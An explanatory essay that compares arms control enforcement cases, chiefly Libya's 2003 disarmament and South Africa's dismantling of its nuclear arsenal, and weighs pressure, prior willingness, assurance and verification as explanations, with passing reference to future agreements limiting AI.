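# Arms control enforcement successes and what distinguished them from failures

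## What counts as enforcement success and which cases are compared

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement, usually between states that distrust each other. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, defines it broadly in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Such an agreement is worth little to a state that expects its rival to cheat. No world police force punishes cheating, so enforcement is left to other states and the inspectors they send.

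Since the late 1980s, a few governments have given up weapons, or accepted strict limits on them, under outside pressure or inspection. South Africa dismantled a nuclear arsenal around 1990. Libya abandoned its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003, Syria handed over a chemical arsenal in 2013–14, and Iran restricted its nuclear program from 2015 to 2018. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987 and cut their long-range nuclear forces under START I, signed in 1991. Scholars and former officials disagree about why these efforts worked and whether some of them worked at all. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence, because any international agreement to limit AI would need a way to make states comply.

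### Terms

Enforcement is what other parties do to make a state keep an obligation, including inspection, pressure, reward and punishment. For example, the UN Security Council enforced the ceasefire terms of the 1991 Gulf War by keeping sanctions on Iraq and sending inspectors to look for its weapons.

Compellence uses a threat to make a state change what it is already doing, whereas deterrence aims to keep it from starting. An example of compellence is the American threat of air strikes that preceded Syria's 2013 agreement to surrender its chemical weapons. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of threats against nuclear weapons programs, explains that compellence is harder than deterrence because the punishment has often begun already, so the threatening state has to convince its target that the punishment will stop.

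Assurance is the promise, whether or not the target believes it, that a threatened punishment will be withheld if the target complies. During the 2003 talks, Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway, and they had to persuade him otherwise. Pauly calls assurance "the conditionality of the stick", which distinguishes it from both the threatened punishment and a reward for complying.

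An inducement, or carrot, is a benefit offered for compliance, such as trade, fuel, money or diplomatic recognition. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. Many writers also count lifting sanctions as an inducement. Pauly objects that lifting sanctions ends a punishment and adds no new benefit. The distinction matters in practice because larger benefits may not persuade a government that doubts sanctions will ever end.

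Most agreements start from a declaration, the state's formal list of the weapons, materials and sites that the agreement covers. In 2013, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state has the ten bombs it declared in the declared bunker and five undeclared bombs in a cave, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

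Inspectors can check correctness by counting and measuring what the state shows them, but to check completeness they have to look for things nobody has shown them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), that changed in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that had accepted full inspection. In 1993 the agency began a reform program to check completeness as well. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model for a supplementary agreement under which states must report more. Even so, the IAEA concedes that it cannot offer absolute certainty that a state is keeping its obligations.

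Inspectors' work is easier when a treaty has a verifiable endpoint, a defined final state that they can confirm the parties have reached. For example, the INF Treaty gave both sides three years from its entry into force to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

### Three tests of success

People who call a case a success may mean that the target did what it had agreed to (compliance), that the weapons were really gone (removal), or that the result lasted (durability). A case can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

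Syria failed on removal, and also on compliance, because the agreement required a full declaration and Syria's was incomplete. It had seemed to pass on both in 2014, when the OPCW had overseen the elimination of the declared stockpile. In May 2026, more than a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors found a large undeclared cache. It included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for Syria's state news agency that the new government added 42 aerial bombs to the declaration and that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. In early November, OPCW inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Inspectors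 found these weapons only after twelve years and a change of government, which is a reason to treat any verdict on removal as provisional.

Iraq in the 1990s was nearly the opposite case. It destroyed its weapons programs after the Gulf War but, as Pauly recounts, would not fully disclose what they had been. The weapons were largely gone, but the Iraqi government had not complied, and the states enforcing the ceasefire did not believe the weapons had been removed. Most people reasonably count Iraq as a failure, since inspection is meant to let other states know that the weapons are gone and act on that knowledge.

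The success rate also depends on how strictly compliance is defined. Pauly counts any nuclear concession made under threat as a success for coercion, even a temporary one, such as closing a facility or canceling a purchase. By that measure, 15 of 21 attempts succeeded, and the successes include Iraq in 1991 and North Korea from 1994 to 2003. The measure suits a study of when threats change behavior, but it is much too generous for judging whether an agreement controlled a weapon.

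North Korea's freeze is an example. The country now has a nuclear arsenal, and outside estimates of its size differ. South Korea's defense minister put it at 80 to 120 weapons and President Trump at 57, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes the IAEA's September report of a new enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The agency relied on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that the agency's head told its board in November that North Korea had also expanded an older plant there.

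The Iran case fails on durability. Iran accepted limits in the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with six powers, and the United States withdrew in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and nuclear sites came under fire again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into the facilities bombed in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before that bombing started, and that the IAEA still does not know its exact location. The agency's figure for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 13, 2025, and according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for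 Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is.

Durability can refer to the disarmament or to the bargain behind it. Libya did not revive its nuclear program, but the bargain held up less well. Eight years after it was made, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi.

### The cases

The table compares six cases usually called successes with two usually called failures. For the nuclear programs of individual states, the column on who applied pressure follows Pauly.

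| Case | What the state gave up | Who pressed | Who inspected | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear weapons program, chemical weapons, longer-range missiles | United States and Britain | American and British teams, IAEA, OPCW | No sign of a revived nuclear program; Qaddafi's government fell in 2011 |
| South Africa, around 1990 | Six finished nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh | United States; in 1977 also the Soviet Union, Britain and France | IAEA, after South Africa had dismantled the bombs | Still without nuclear weapons |
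| Syria, 2013–14 | Declared chemical arsenal, about 1,300 tonnes | United States and Russia, then the UN Security Council | OPCW, with the UN | Inspectors are still finding undeclared items, with the new government's help |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges | United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU | IAEA | Deal defunct; no inspector access to the bombed sites; uranium stock unverified |
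| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, nearly 2,700 in total | Each superpower pressed the other | Each superpower inspected the other | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces above 6,000 counted warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers a side | Each superpower pressed the other | Each superpower inspected the other | Expired in 2009; its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with no replacement |
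| Iraq, 1991–98 (failure) | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, longer-range missiles | United States, largely through the UN Security Council | A UN special commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA | US-led forces invaded in 2003 and found no active weapons programs |
| North Korea, 1994–2003 (failure) | Plutonium production at Yongbyon, frozen but not dismantled | United States, South Korea, China and Russia | IAEA | Nuclear-armed and expanding enrichment; no inspectors in the country |

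### Six explanations

Six explanations of the successes compete, and different cases support each one best. The first is pressure, the view that governments disarm when threats and sanctions make keeping the weapons worse for them than giving them up. Many officials read Libya's decision this way. The second is prior willingness, the view that leaders had already stopped wanting the weapons, as South Africa's had, and outsiders only hastened or witnessed the result. The third is great-power unity, meaning agreement among the strongest states on what the target must do, as when Syria's protector, Russia, joined the United States in demanding that Syria disarm. The fourth is reciprocal steps, in which each side makes a limited move in return for one by the other, as in the Iran deal, so neither has to trust the other very far. The fifth is countable limits, the view that agreements hold when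 they restrict objects inspectors can count, such as the missiles and launchers of the INF Treaty and START I. The sixth is assurance, the view that states comply only if they expect compliance to end the punishment. The best evidence for it is a failure, Iraq, where Saddam Hussein came to expect sanctions whatever he did.

Some of these explanations can be true together, since an agreement might need both countable limits and believable assurance. Pressure and prior willingness are harder to combine, because if South Africa's leaders would have given up the bomb anyway, sanctions explain little of their decision.

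### What a few cases can show

Cases like these are scarce. Pauly counts 34 states that have pursued nuclear weapons, of which 14 faced economic or military threats to make them stop. Six explanations, each either present or absent in a given case, can combine in 64 ways. Eight cases can cover at most eight of those combinations, which is too few for any statistical method to separate the effects of the explanations.

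Also, most of the cases are discussed because they succeeded, so anything the successes have in common can look like a cause. Inspectors were present in all six successes, for example, but they were also present in Iraq. Threats and sanctions preceded Libya's decision, but North Korea has also faced many of both. The table needs to include failures for this reason, though two are hardly enough.

Governments' own choices also affect which cases there are to compare. States that expect to give in to sanctions may never start a weapons program, so those that do start one are likely to be harder to move. Threatening states may also prefer targets they think will yield. Pauly adds that a state whose assurances aren't believed will rarely get a bargain, so broken assurances are rarer in the record than the fear of them would suggest. The cases are also not independent of one another. Qaddafi watched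 the invasion of Iraq while he negotiated, and Iran's leaders made their deal four years after seeing him overthrown and killed.

The cases also differ in many ways at once. South Africa was friendly with the United States, its main coercer, while Libya was an enemy. Libya's nuclear program was primitive, whereas Iran could enrich uranium in quantity. The superpowers were roughly equal and could each respond in kind if the other cheated, but the smaller states could not do that to the powers pressuring them.

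Pauly instead compares each state when it refused with the same state later, when it gave in. Size, region and form of government mostly stay the same between the two dates, so this comparison is much cleaner than one between Libya and South Africa. But it doesn't isolate each cause as an experiment would. In 2003, Libya saw another Arab state invaded and received private reassurance from Britain and America within the same few months, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

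The successes look even more unusual when compared with the wider set of treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database, built at Uppsala University, of arms control agreements since 1817. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 of these agreements by the oversight they provide. The strongest oversight requires parties to submit to verification by someone with rights of access. Under the next level, states report on themselves and nobody checks. The weakest only lets a party raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, the largest group, have no oversight at all. Agreements with real inspection are only part of the remaining 60 percent or so, which also includes self-reporting and consultation. Those with real inspection also cluster in time, with 17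 concluded in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

These figures come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and they give a minor regional pact the same weight as START I. The definition of verification is also a little loose. Tefera and colleagues describe it as the work of an independent body, yet they include the INF Treaty and START I, under which the two parties inspected each other. These problems do little to change the main finding that inspection is unusual.

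*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues at the same event, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The score combines six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the JCPOA (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, though the weapons it covers are no less frightening. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the decimals mean little, but the gap is wide. The table above includes three of the top four agreements, and the fourth, New START, is START I's successor.

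Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics around a negotiation explain these outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. If they are right, it is harder to credit inspection with the successes. Governments that are ready to comply may also be the ones that accept intrusive inspectors, so strict verification and good compliance could appear together even if the inspectors changed nobody's behavior.

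## Libya in 2003 and the case for pressure

On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein six days earlier, and the Bush administration connected the two events. In a 2004 election debate, President George W. Bush said Libya had understood that America would enforce its doctrine. Vice President Dick Cheney called Libya's decision "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Who “Won” Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2006) collects these statements along with those of officials who disagreed. The Washington Times (2004) quoted Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that Qaddafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had made clear how dangerous his position was.

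The simplest version of the pressure view is that Qaddafi watched the United States overthrow an Arab dictator whom it accused of hiding weapons, and disarmed so that it wouldn't happen to him.

A broader version of this view also credits sanctions. The United States embargoed Libyan crude oil in 1982 and imposed comprehensive sanctions in 1986, and the UN added its own in 1992. American firms had built much of Libya's oil industry, so the country depended on American parts it could no longer buy. In 1999 the head of the state oil company said its staff had been searching junkyards for parts to recondition. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the chapter on Libya in Pauly's book. Economic output fell 30 percent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 percent in 1994. Qaddafi also survived a coup attempt in 1993 and then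 faced an Islamist insurgency. In the late 1990s Libya approached the Clinton administration, hoping to end its isolation. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) saw this as the delayed effect of decades of sanctions.

The Washington Institute's *Libya's WMD Renunciation* argues that it was the American sanctions that mattered, because the UN had permanently lifted its own in September 2003, three months before Libya's decision. That is a fair point about the last stage, but Libya was richer by then. Its oil revenue had risen from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year in 2000–03, because prices had more than doubled. The economy was at its worst in the mid-1990s, when Libya was restarting its nuclear program. Sanctions therefore explain Qaddafi's desire for a settlement better than his decision to accept one in 2003.

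### From the air strikes to the secret talks

In April 1986, terrorists backed by Libya bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Ten days later American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. Qaddafi then said the Arabs needed an atomic bomb to defend themselves, and parts for a uranium conversion plant soon began arriving in Libya in secret, which suggests that fear of American force was not enough to disarm him. Pauly argues that Qaddafi was defiant because the Reagan administration was trying to get rid of him, so no concession on weapons would have satisfied it.

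In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991. The Security Council then banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it, and in 1993 froze Libyan funds abroad and barred the sale of some oil equipment. In early 1992 Libya explored talks with the United States through two former American officials, one of them the former senator Gary Hart. The United States, under pressure from the victims' families, refused to talk until Libya handed over the suspects. In 1995 Libya turned again to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

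By 1997 the UN sanctions were losing support. Russia, the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity all wanted a compromise on Lockerbie. So in August 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands. The UN would suspend its sanctions when Libya delivered the suspects to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, but American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Previously, conceding on one dispute would have brought Libya little relief, because the other would have kept the penalties in place. Qaddafi still worried about a trap. He agreed only after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, promised in a letter that the trial would not be used to undermine the regime. Libya handed over the two men in April 1999.

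Secret talks with the United States and Britain opened in Geneva a month later, and critics of the pressure view rely heavily on what Libya offered there. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, recalls in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* (2004) that Libya's representatives were ready to surrender their weapons programs four years before the invasion of Iraq. He and his colleagues did not take up the offer because they had made a Lockerbie settlement the condition for going further. Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Lockerbie negotiations at the State Department in 2001, agrees in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004) that Libya's decision to disarm grew out of years of diplomacy.

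Indyk's account supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. In 1999 Libya offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and open its chemical facilities to inspection, and Indyk thought its nuclear program barely existed. The program grew quickly after that. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya received two advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Qaddafi may have wanted the program as insurance in case the talks failed, which is how Pauly reads it. Either way, the 1999 offer is good evidence that he would have traded his chemical weapons without a war in Iraq, but weak evidence that he would have traded the nuclear program.

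### The negotiations of 2003

The next approach came through intelligence services. A British minister had raised the weapons with Qaddafi in August 2002, and Prime Minister Tony Blair followed up with a letter. According to Miller's *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam was already trying to open a back channel that year. In early 2003, Saif and Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons.

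An MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on March 20, the day the Iraq war began, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017). William Tobey served on Bush's National Security Council staff and later interviewed several of the negotiators. Leverett is therefore right that Libya made its approach before the invasion, so the invasion itself can't have been the cause. But the threat of it could have been, because Qaddafi could see the invasion coming. He told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that month that once Bush had finished with Iraq, it would soon be clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya was next.

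Bush and Blair left the talks to Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6. Three meetings between April and August produced little. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and a sign of good faith, but Kappes would promise nothing until Libya had verifiably disarmed. In September Qaddafi met the two men in an office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He raged against the West for almost fifteen minutes, then said he wanted to "clean the file". He denied having the weapons and bristled at the word "inspections", but said technical experts might make "visits".

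By then the CIA had informants inside Khan's network, who revealed that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On October 3 the ship docked at Taranto, in southern Italy, where the authorities removed five large containers. The manifest listed thousands of centrifuge parts as used machine parts. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, didn't know about the talks and planned a press conference about the seizure. The CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. On October 7 Allen told the Libyans privately about the seizure. They replied that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began.

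A team of American and British experts arrived twelve days later for the first of the two technical visits. The Libyans gave information about missiles and chemical weapons but hid much of the nuclear program. To get answers, the visitors at one point packed their bags and threatened to leave. On November 20, at a hotel in the Cotswolds in England, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of a conversation between Khan and Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear program, about enriching uranium. On the second visit, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans admitted they had been seeking nuclear weapons. They showed the experts their uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and about 25 tons of mustard agent, and they surrendered the warhead designs.

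American troops captured Saddam on December 13, 2003. In response, the Libyans suggested a postponement and asked again for a promise that the United States would not try to overthrow Qaddafi. In London on December 16, the two sides argued for six hours over a public statement, because the Libyan draft did not mention any banned weapons. On December 18, Blair spoke with Qaddafi by telephone for half an hour. Qaddafi feared that the United States would attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised that a clear statement would get a positive response, and Libya made the announcement the next day.

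This sequence contradicts Cheney's version. Libya had disclosed the most secret parts of its program before Saddam's capture, and the capture nearly delayed the deal.

### What left Libya, and who checked

American and British experts worked quickly, flying out the most sensitive material in January 2004 and shipping out most of the rest in March. Tobey gives most of the quantities in the table below. The figure for mustard agent is from the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya*, and the terms for the shorter-range missiles are from the Arms Control Association.

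| Item | Quantity | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Flown out in January 2004 |
| Centrifuge equipment | Components for thousands of machines, with 38 tons of high-strength steel for making more | Flown and shipped out, January and March 2004 |
| Uranium conversion plant | One, in modules, never operated | Shipped out in March 2004 |
| Chemical munitions | More than 3,000, all unfilled | Crushed in Libya in early 2004 |
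| Mustard agent | About 23 tons declared to the OPCW | Moved to a remote site to await destruction |
| Scud C missiles (600 km) | A handful, with launchers | Shipped out in March 2004 |
| Scud B missiles (300 km) | Number not given | Left with Libya, which had five years to destroy them |

Tobey's 25 tons of agent and the declared 23 may differ only in units, since 25 American tons are about 23 tonnes. Almost ten years after the declaration, Libya had destroyed only about half of its chemical agents and their ingredients, and in 2011 a new government found filled shells that Qaddafi had never declared. The removal also left behind nearly all of the 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate that Libya had imported between 1978 and 1981. It stayed in drums at Sabha, in the desert, for the IAEA to measure.

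American and British teams carried out the removal, and the IAEA verified the nuclear part. Its inspectors watched the centrifuge equipment leave between February 28 and March 9, 2004, and sealed the enriched uranium fuel from Libya's research reactor for shipment to Russia. Libya gave them prompt access to every location they asked for, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Donald Mahley, who ran the American operation, contrasted this with Iraq, where UN inspectors had to extract information from unwilling hosts. In September 2004 Paula DeSutter, the State Department official responsible for verification, told Congress that the work was essentially complete and that the last American team had left two days earlier (*Completion of Verification Work in Libya*, 2004).

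The IAEA spent four more years checking whether Libya's declaration was complete. Libya's first account covered twenty years of secret work in four pages, and Libya had few documents to support it. But because Libya had bought almost everything abroad, inspectors were able to interview members of Khan's network and compare Libya's statements with payment and shipping documents. This would have been much harder with a country that had built its own centrifuges. In September 2008 the IAEA reported that the issues it had raised were no longer outstanding. It described Libya's statements as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has found nothing to contradict a state's account but has too little information to confirm it.

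### Real program or junk

Pressure explains less of Qaddafi's decision if the nuclear program he gave up was worthless. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Libyan and Iraqi nuclear programs, comes close to that view in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. She describes Libya's program as a series of initiatives that collapsed, mostly because the state was too weak to run them.

The technical record supports her argument. From December 2002, Libya received large quantities of parts for its advanced centrifuges, but none of the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge can't work. It had started to install three small groups of an older model but finished none. Khan's network had agreed to supply 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and delivered about a tenth of that in three cylinders. One of them held depleted uranium, which contains less of the isotope a bomb needs than natural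 uranium does. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or manufactured the components of a weapon. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that key parts were missing from the warhead design and that the warhead would not have fitted Libya's Scud C missiles.

Libyan officials differed on how much Qaddafi had given up. When Braut-Hegghammer interviewed officials in 2005 and 2006, some told her there had not been much of a program and that Libya had got a lot for it. Saif al-Islam and Matuq told her that Libya had been five years away from being able to build a weapon. She thinks that estimate was clearly unrealistic but allows that they may have believed it.

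Both men had reasons to talk the program up. Matuq had run it, and many officials felt by then that Libya had received too little in return. Libya's spending is better evidence. Pauly estimates that Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant in late 2001 or early 2002. The shipments continued during the secret talks. A government that thought its program was worthless would hardly have kept buying equipment for it, though it might have bought some as a bargaining chip. Most likely, Qaddafi gave up poor equipment that he believed was a few years from producing a bomb. His decision therefore needs an explanation, but the case is little help in judging whether pressure would move a state with a working arsenal.

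### Fear and reassurance

Jentleson and Whytock try to explain why American policy failed in the 1980s and succeeded in 2003. They argue that a coercing state has to limit its demands to a change of policy, link each benefit to a concession, and make refusal look costly. The Reagan administration threatened Qaddafi but wanted to remove him from power. The first President Bush and Clinton dropped that aim and won UN sanctions, but for years they refused to negotiate. Washington met all three conditions only from 1999. Libya had changed too. Officials who wanted foreign investment won Qaddafi's support in 1998, and al-Qaeda had become his enemy as well as the West's. Jentleson and Whytock accept that force in Iraq and Afghanistan made some difference but think it was probably not the most important factor. They say the Iraq war could even have reassured Qaddafi, because it tied down the American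 army.

Jentleson and Whytock's account explains the failure of 1986 well but is weaker on the timing, since Libya bought most of its nuclear equipment after 1999, when the supposedly balanced policy was already in place. Their partial answer is that the talks were mostly about Lockerbie until the British raised the weapons in August 2002. That narrows the relevant period to sixteen months, during which the threat of war, British reassurance and Western intelligence about the program all increased together.

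Pauly separates them by looking at what Libya did each time the threat rose. Libya's foreign minister later recalled that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons himself if Qaddafi didn't. Libya went ahead with its largest purchase from Khan. As the Iraq war began, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts, and after Saddam's capture they asked for promises about Qaddafi's survival. In Pauly's view, the rising threat made Qaddafi more willing to consider a deal but also more afraid that the Americans would attack once he had confessed.

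Pauly also finds that Libya confessed only to what the other side already knew. Qaddafi denied everything in September, agreed to a visit after the BBC China seizure, and revealed the core of the program after the recording. Confessing was dangerous if it gave Washington a reason to attack, but much less so if Washington already had the proof and had kept quiet about it. Libya continued to hold back after the deal. It told the IAEA that it had turned to Khan in 1995, then revised its account in 2007 and 2008 after members of the network gave inspectors a different story, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Libya had little reason to fear an American attack in those years, so some of the earlier concealment may also have happened simply because it was reluctant to admit more than it had to.

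The pressure and assurance readings are hardest to tell apart in the BBC China episode. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the seizure convinced his father that the British and Americans were acting in good faith. But they had also just caught Libya in a lie and shown that they could stop its shipments. Tobey thinks this intelligence persuaded the Libyans that the program was unlikely to succeed, which is also a form of pressure. In November Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have presented the recording at the UN, as he had presented the case against Iraq. Kappes then passed on a personal message of friendship from Bush.

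Reassurance had not been enough by itself either. In the fall of 2001 the American negotiator, William Burns, told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change, and they still would not discuss the nuclear program seriously. Pauly does not claim that reassurance alone would have been enough, and considers a credible threat necessary. So a modest version of the pressure view still holds, in which sanctions and the fear of attack got Qaddafi to negotiate and keep negotiating, but did not get him to agree to a deal.

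How much weight each part deserves depends on Qaddafi's motives, and the witnesses are not neutral. Bush and Cheney were running for reelection, Indyk and Leverett were defending diplomacy they had worked on, and Saif al-Islam did not want to describe his father as frightened. Libyan government records might settle the question, but nobody outside the country knows what happened to them after the 2011 war.

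## South Africa and the case for prior willingness

South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and destroyed all of it. It took apart its six finished bombs in secret in 1990 and 1991, before any inspector arrived and without negotiating with anyone. Libya, by contrast, negotiated for nine months over a nuclear program that had not produced a bomb.

South Africa is the best case for prior willingness, the view that enforcement mostly confirms a choice already made. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and oversaw the dismantling of its nuclear weapons, drew roughly that lesson, arguing that lasting disarmament takes a political decision by a country's own leaders. Pressure from a distant superpower can help, but in his view too much isolation pushes a government toward the bomb.

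### De Klerk's decision

F. W. de Klerk became president on September 20, 1989, after a stroke had weakened his predecessor, P. W. Botha. That month he told a few ministers and officials that he wanted the world to respect South Africa again, and that this would require full democracy and the end of the nuclear arsenal. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the chapter on South Africa in Pauly's book, includes Stumpf's recollection of the meeting.

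Besides the six complete bombs, South Africa had the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. All used a simple "gun" design, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. South Africa's bombs used uranium enriched to 80 percent or more, and each needed about 55 kilograms.

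De Klerk approved the dismantling in principle in November 1989 and confirmed it in a written order on February 26, 1990. He chose to have technicians take apart one bomb at a time instead of first destroying half of every bomb. This was slower but left South Africa with a deterrent until the last one was gone, according to Barletta and Ellington's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999). A retired nuclear physicist, Wynand Mouton, audited the work. The technicians melted down the uranium and cut up, melted or detonated the sensitive parts. The last uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of September 5, 1991.

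By then South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. It joined on July 10 and signed its inspection agreement on September 16. On October 30 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, which did not mention the bombs. On March 17, 1993, De Klerk ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, and they finished on March 23. The next day he told parliament about the bombs.

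### Why the government gave up its bombs

South Africa had built the bombs out of fear of the Soviet Union and its allies, above all the Cuban force in Angola, which reached 50,000 soldiers. It planned to reveal or test a bomb in a crisis so that the United States would step in. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola, and Stumpf says the arsenal then became superfluous and even a liability.

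The timing fits this explanation only partly. South Africa built another bomb as late as 1989, after the Cuban agreement, and was still paying for new weapons laboratories. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which writers also often cite, came in December 1991, after the bombs had been dismantled. The reduced threat made disarmament safer, but Botha's government did not disarm in response.

De Klerk emphasized isolation. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, after a briefing on sanctions, oil shortages and foreign debt, he said the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but he wanted to negotiate before it had to yield. He was talking mainly about apartheid, the system of white minority rule, but he believed South Africa had to give up both apartheid and the bomb to regain its place in the world.

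Pauly regards the end of apartheid as the immediate cause of disarmament, but for a less creditable reason. White leaders expected to lose power to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) and did not want a Black-majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. They also worried about controlling the weapons during the upheaval. The timing supports this, since De Klerk legalized the ANC less than three months after he approved the dismantling. But he also left the next government hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, under IAEA inspection. If he had cared only about keeping the bomb from the ANC, he would have had good reason to remove the uranium too.

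The evidence doesn't allow a precise ranking of these motives. The clearest change between the last bomb and the order to dismantle was that South Africa had a new president with a different plan for the country's future. That supports the case for prior willingness, though sanctions had helped to persuade De Klerk that white rule could not last.

### Why sanctions failed in the 1980s

In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites photographed preparations for an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. After the Carter administration threatened serious consequences, South Africa canceled the test, which would have used a device without enriched uranium, and assured Washington that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. It completed its first bomb in November 1979. Andre Buys, who later led the program's working group on strategy, recalled reasoning that if he had to take the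 punishment anyway, "I at least want to be guilty."

The South African government expected punishment for apartheid whatever it did about the bomb. The United States had cut off reactor fuel and kept the money South Africa had already paid for it, even though the reactor was under IAEA inspection. In 1977, after a debate largely about apartheid, the IAEA's board took away South Africa's seat. Stumpf says these events convinced the government that joining the NPT would be worthless without political reform at home.

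Sanctions hurt South Africa's economy. Financial sanctions cost the country between $15 billion and $27 billion by one estimate, and inflation passed 15 percent by the end of the 1980s. In September 1985 Botha and his senior ministers reviewed the nuclear program under this pressure. They dropped plans to make plutonium, but they kept the target of seven bombs, approved a new laboratory, and did not consider joining the NPT.

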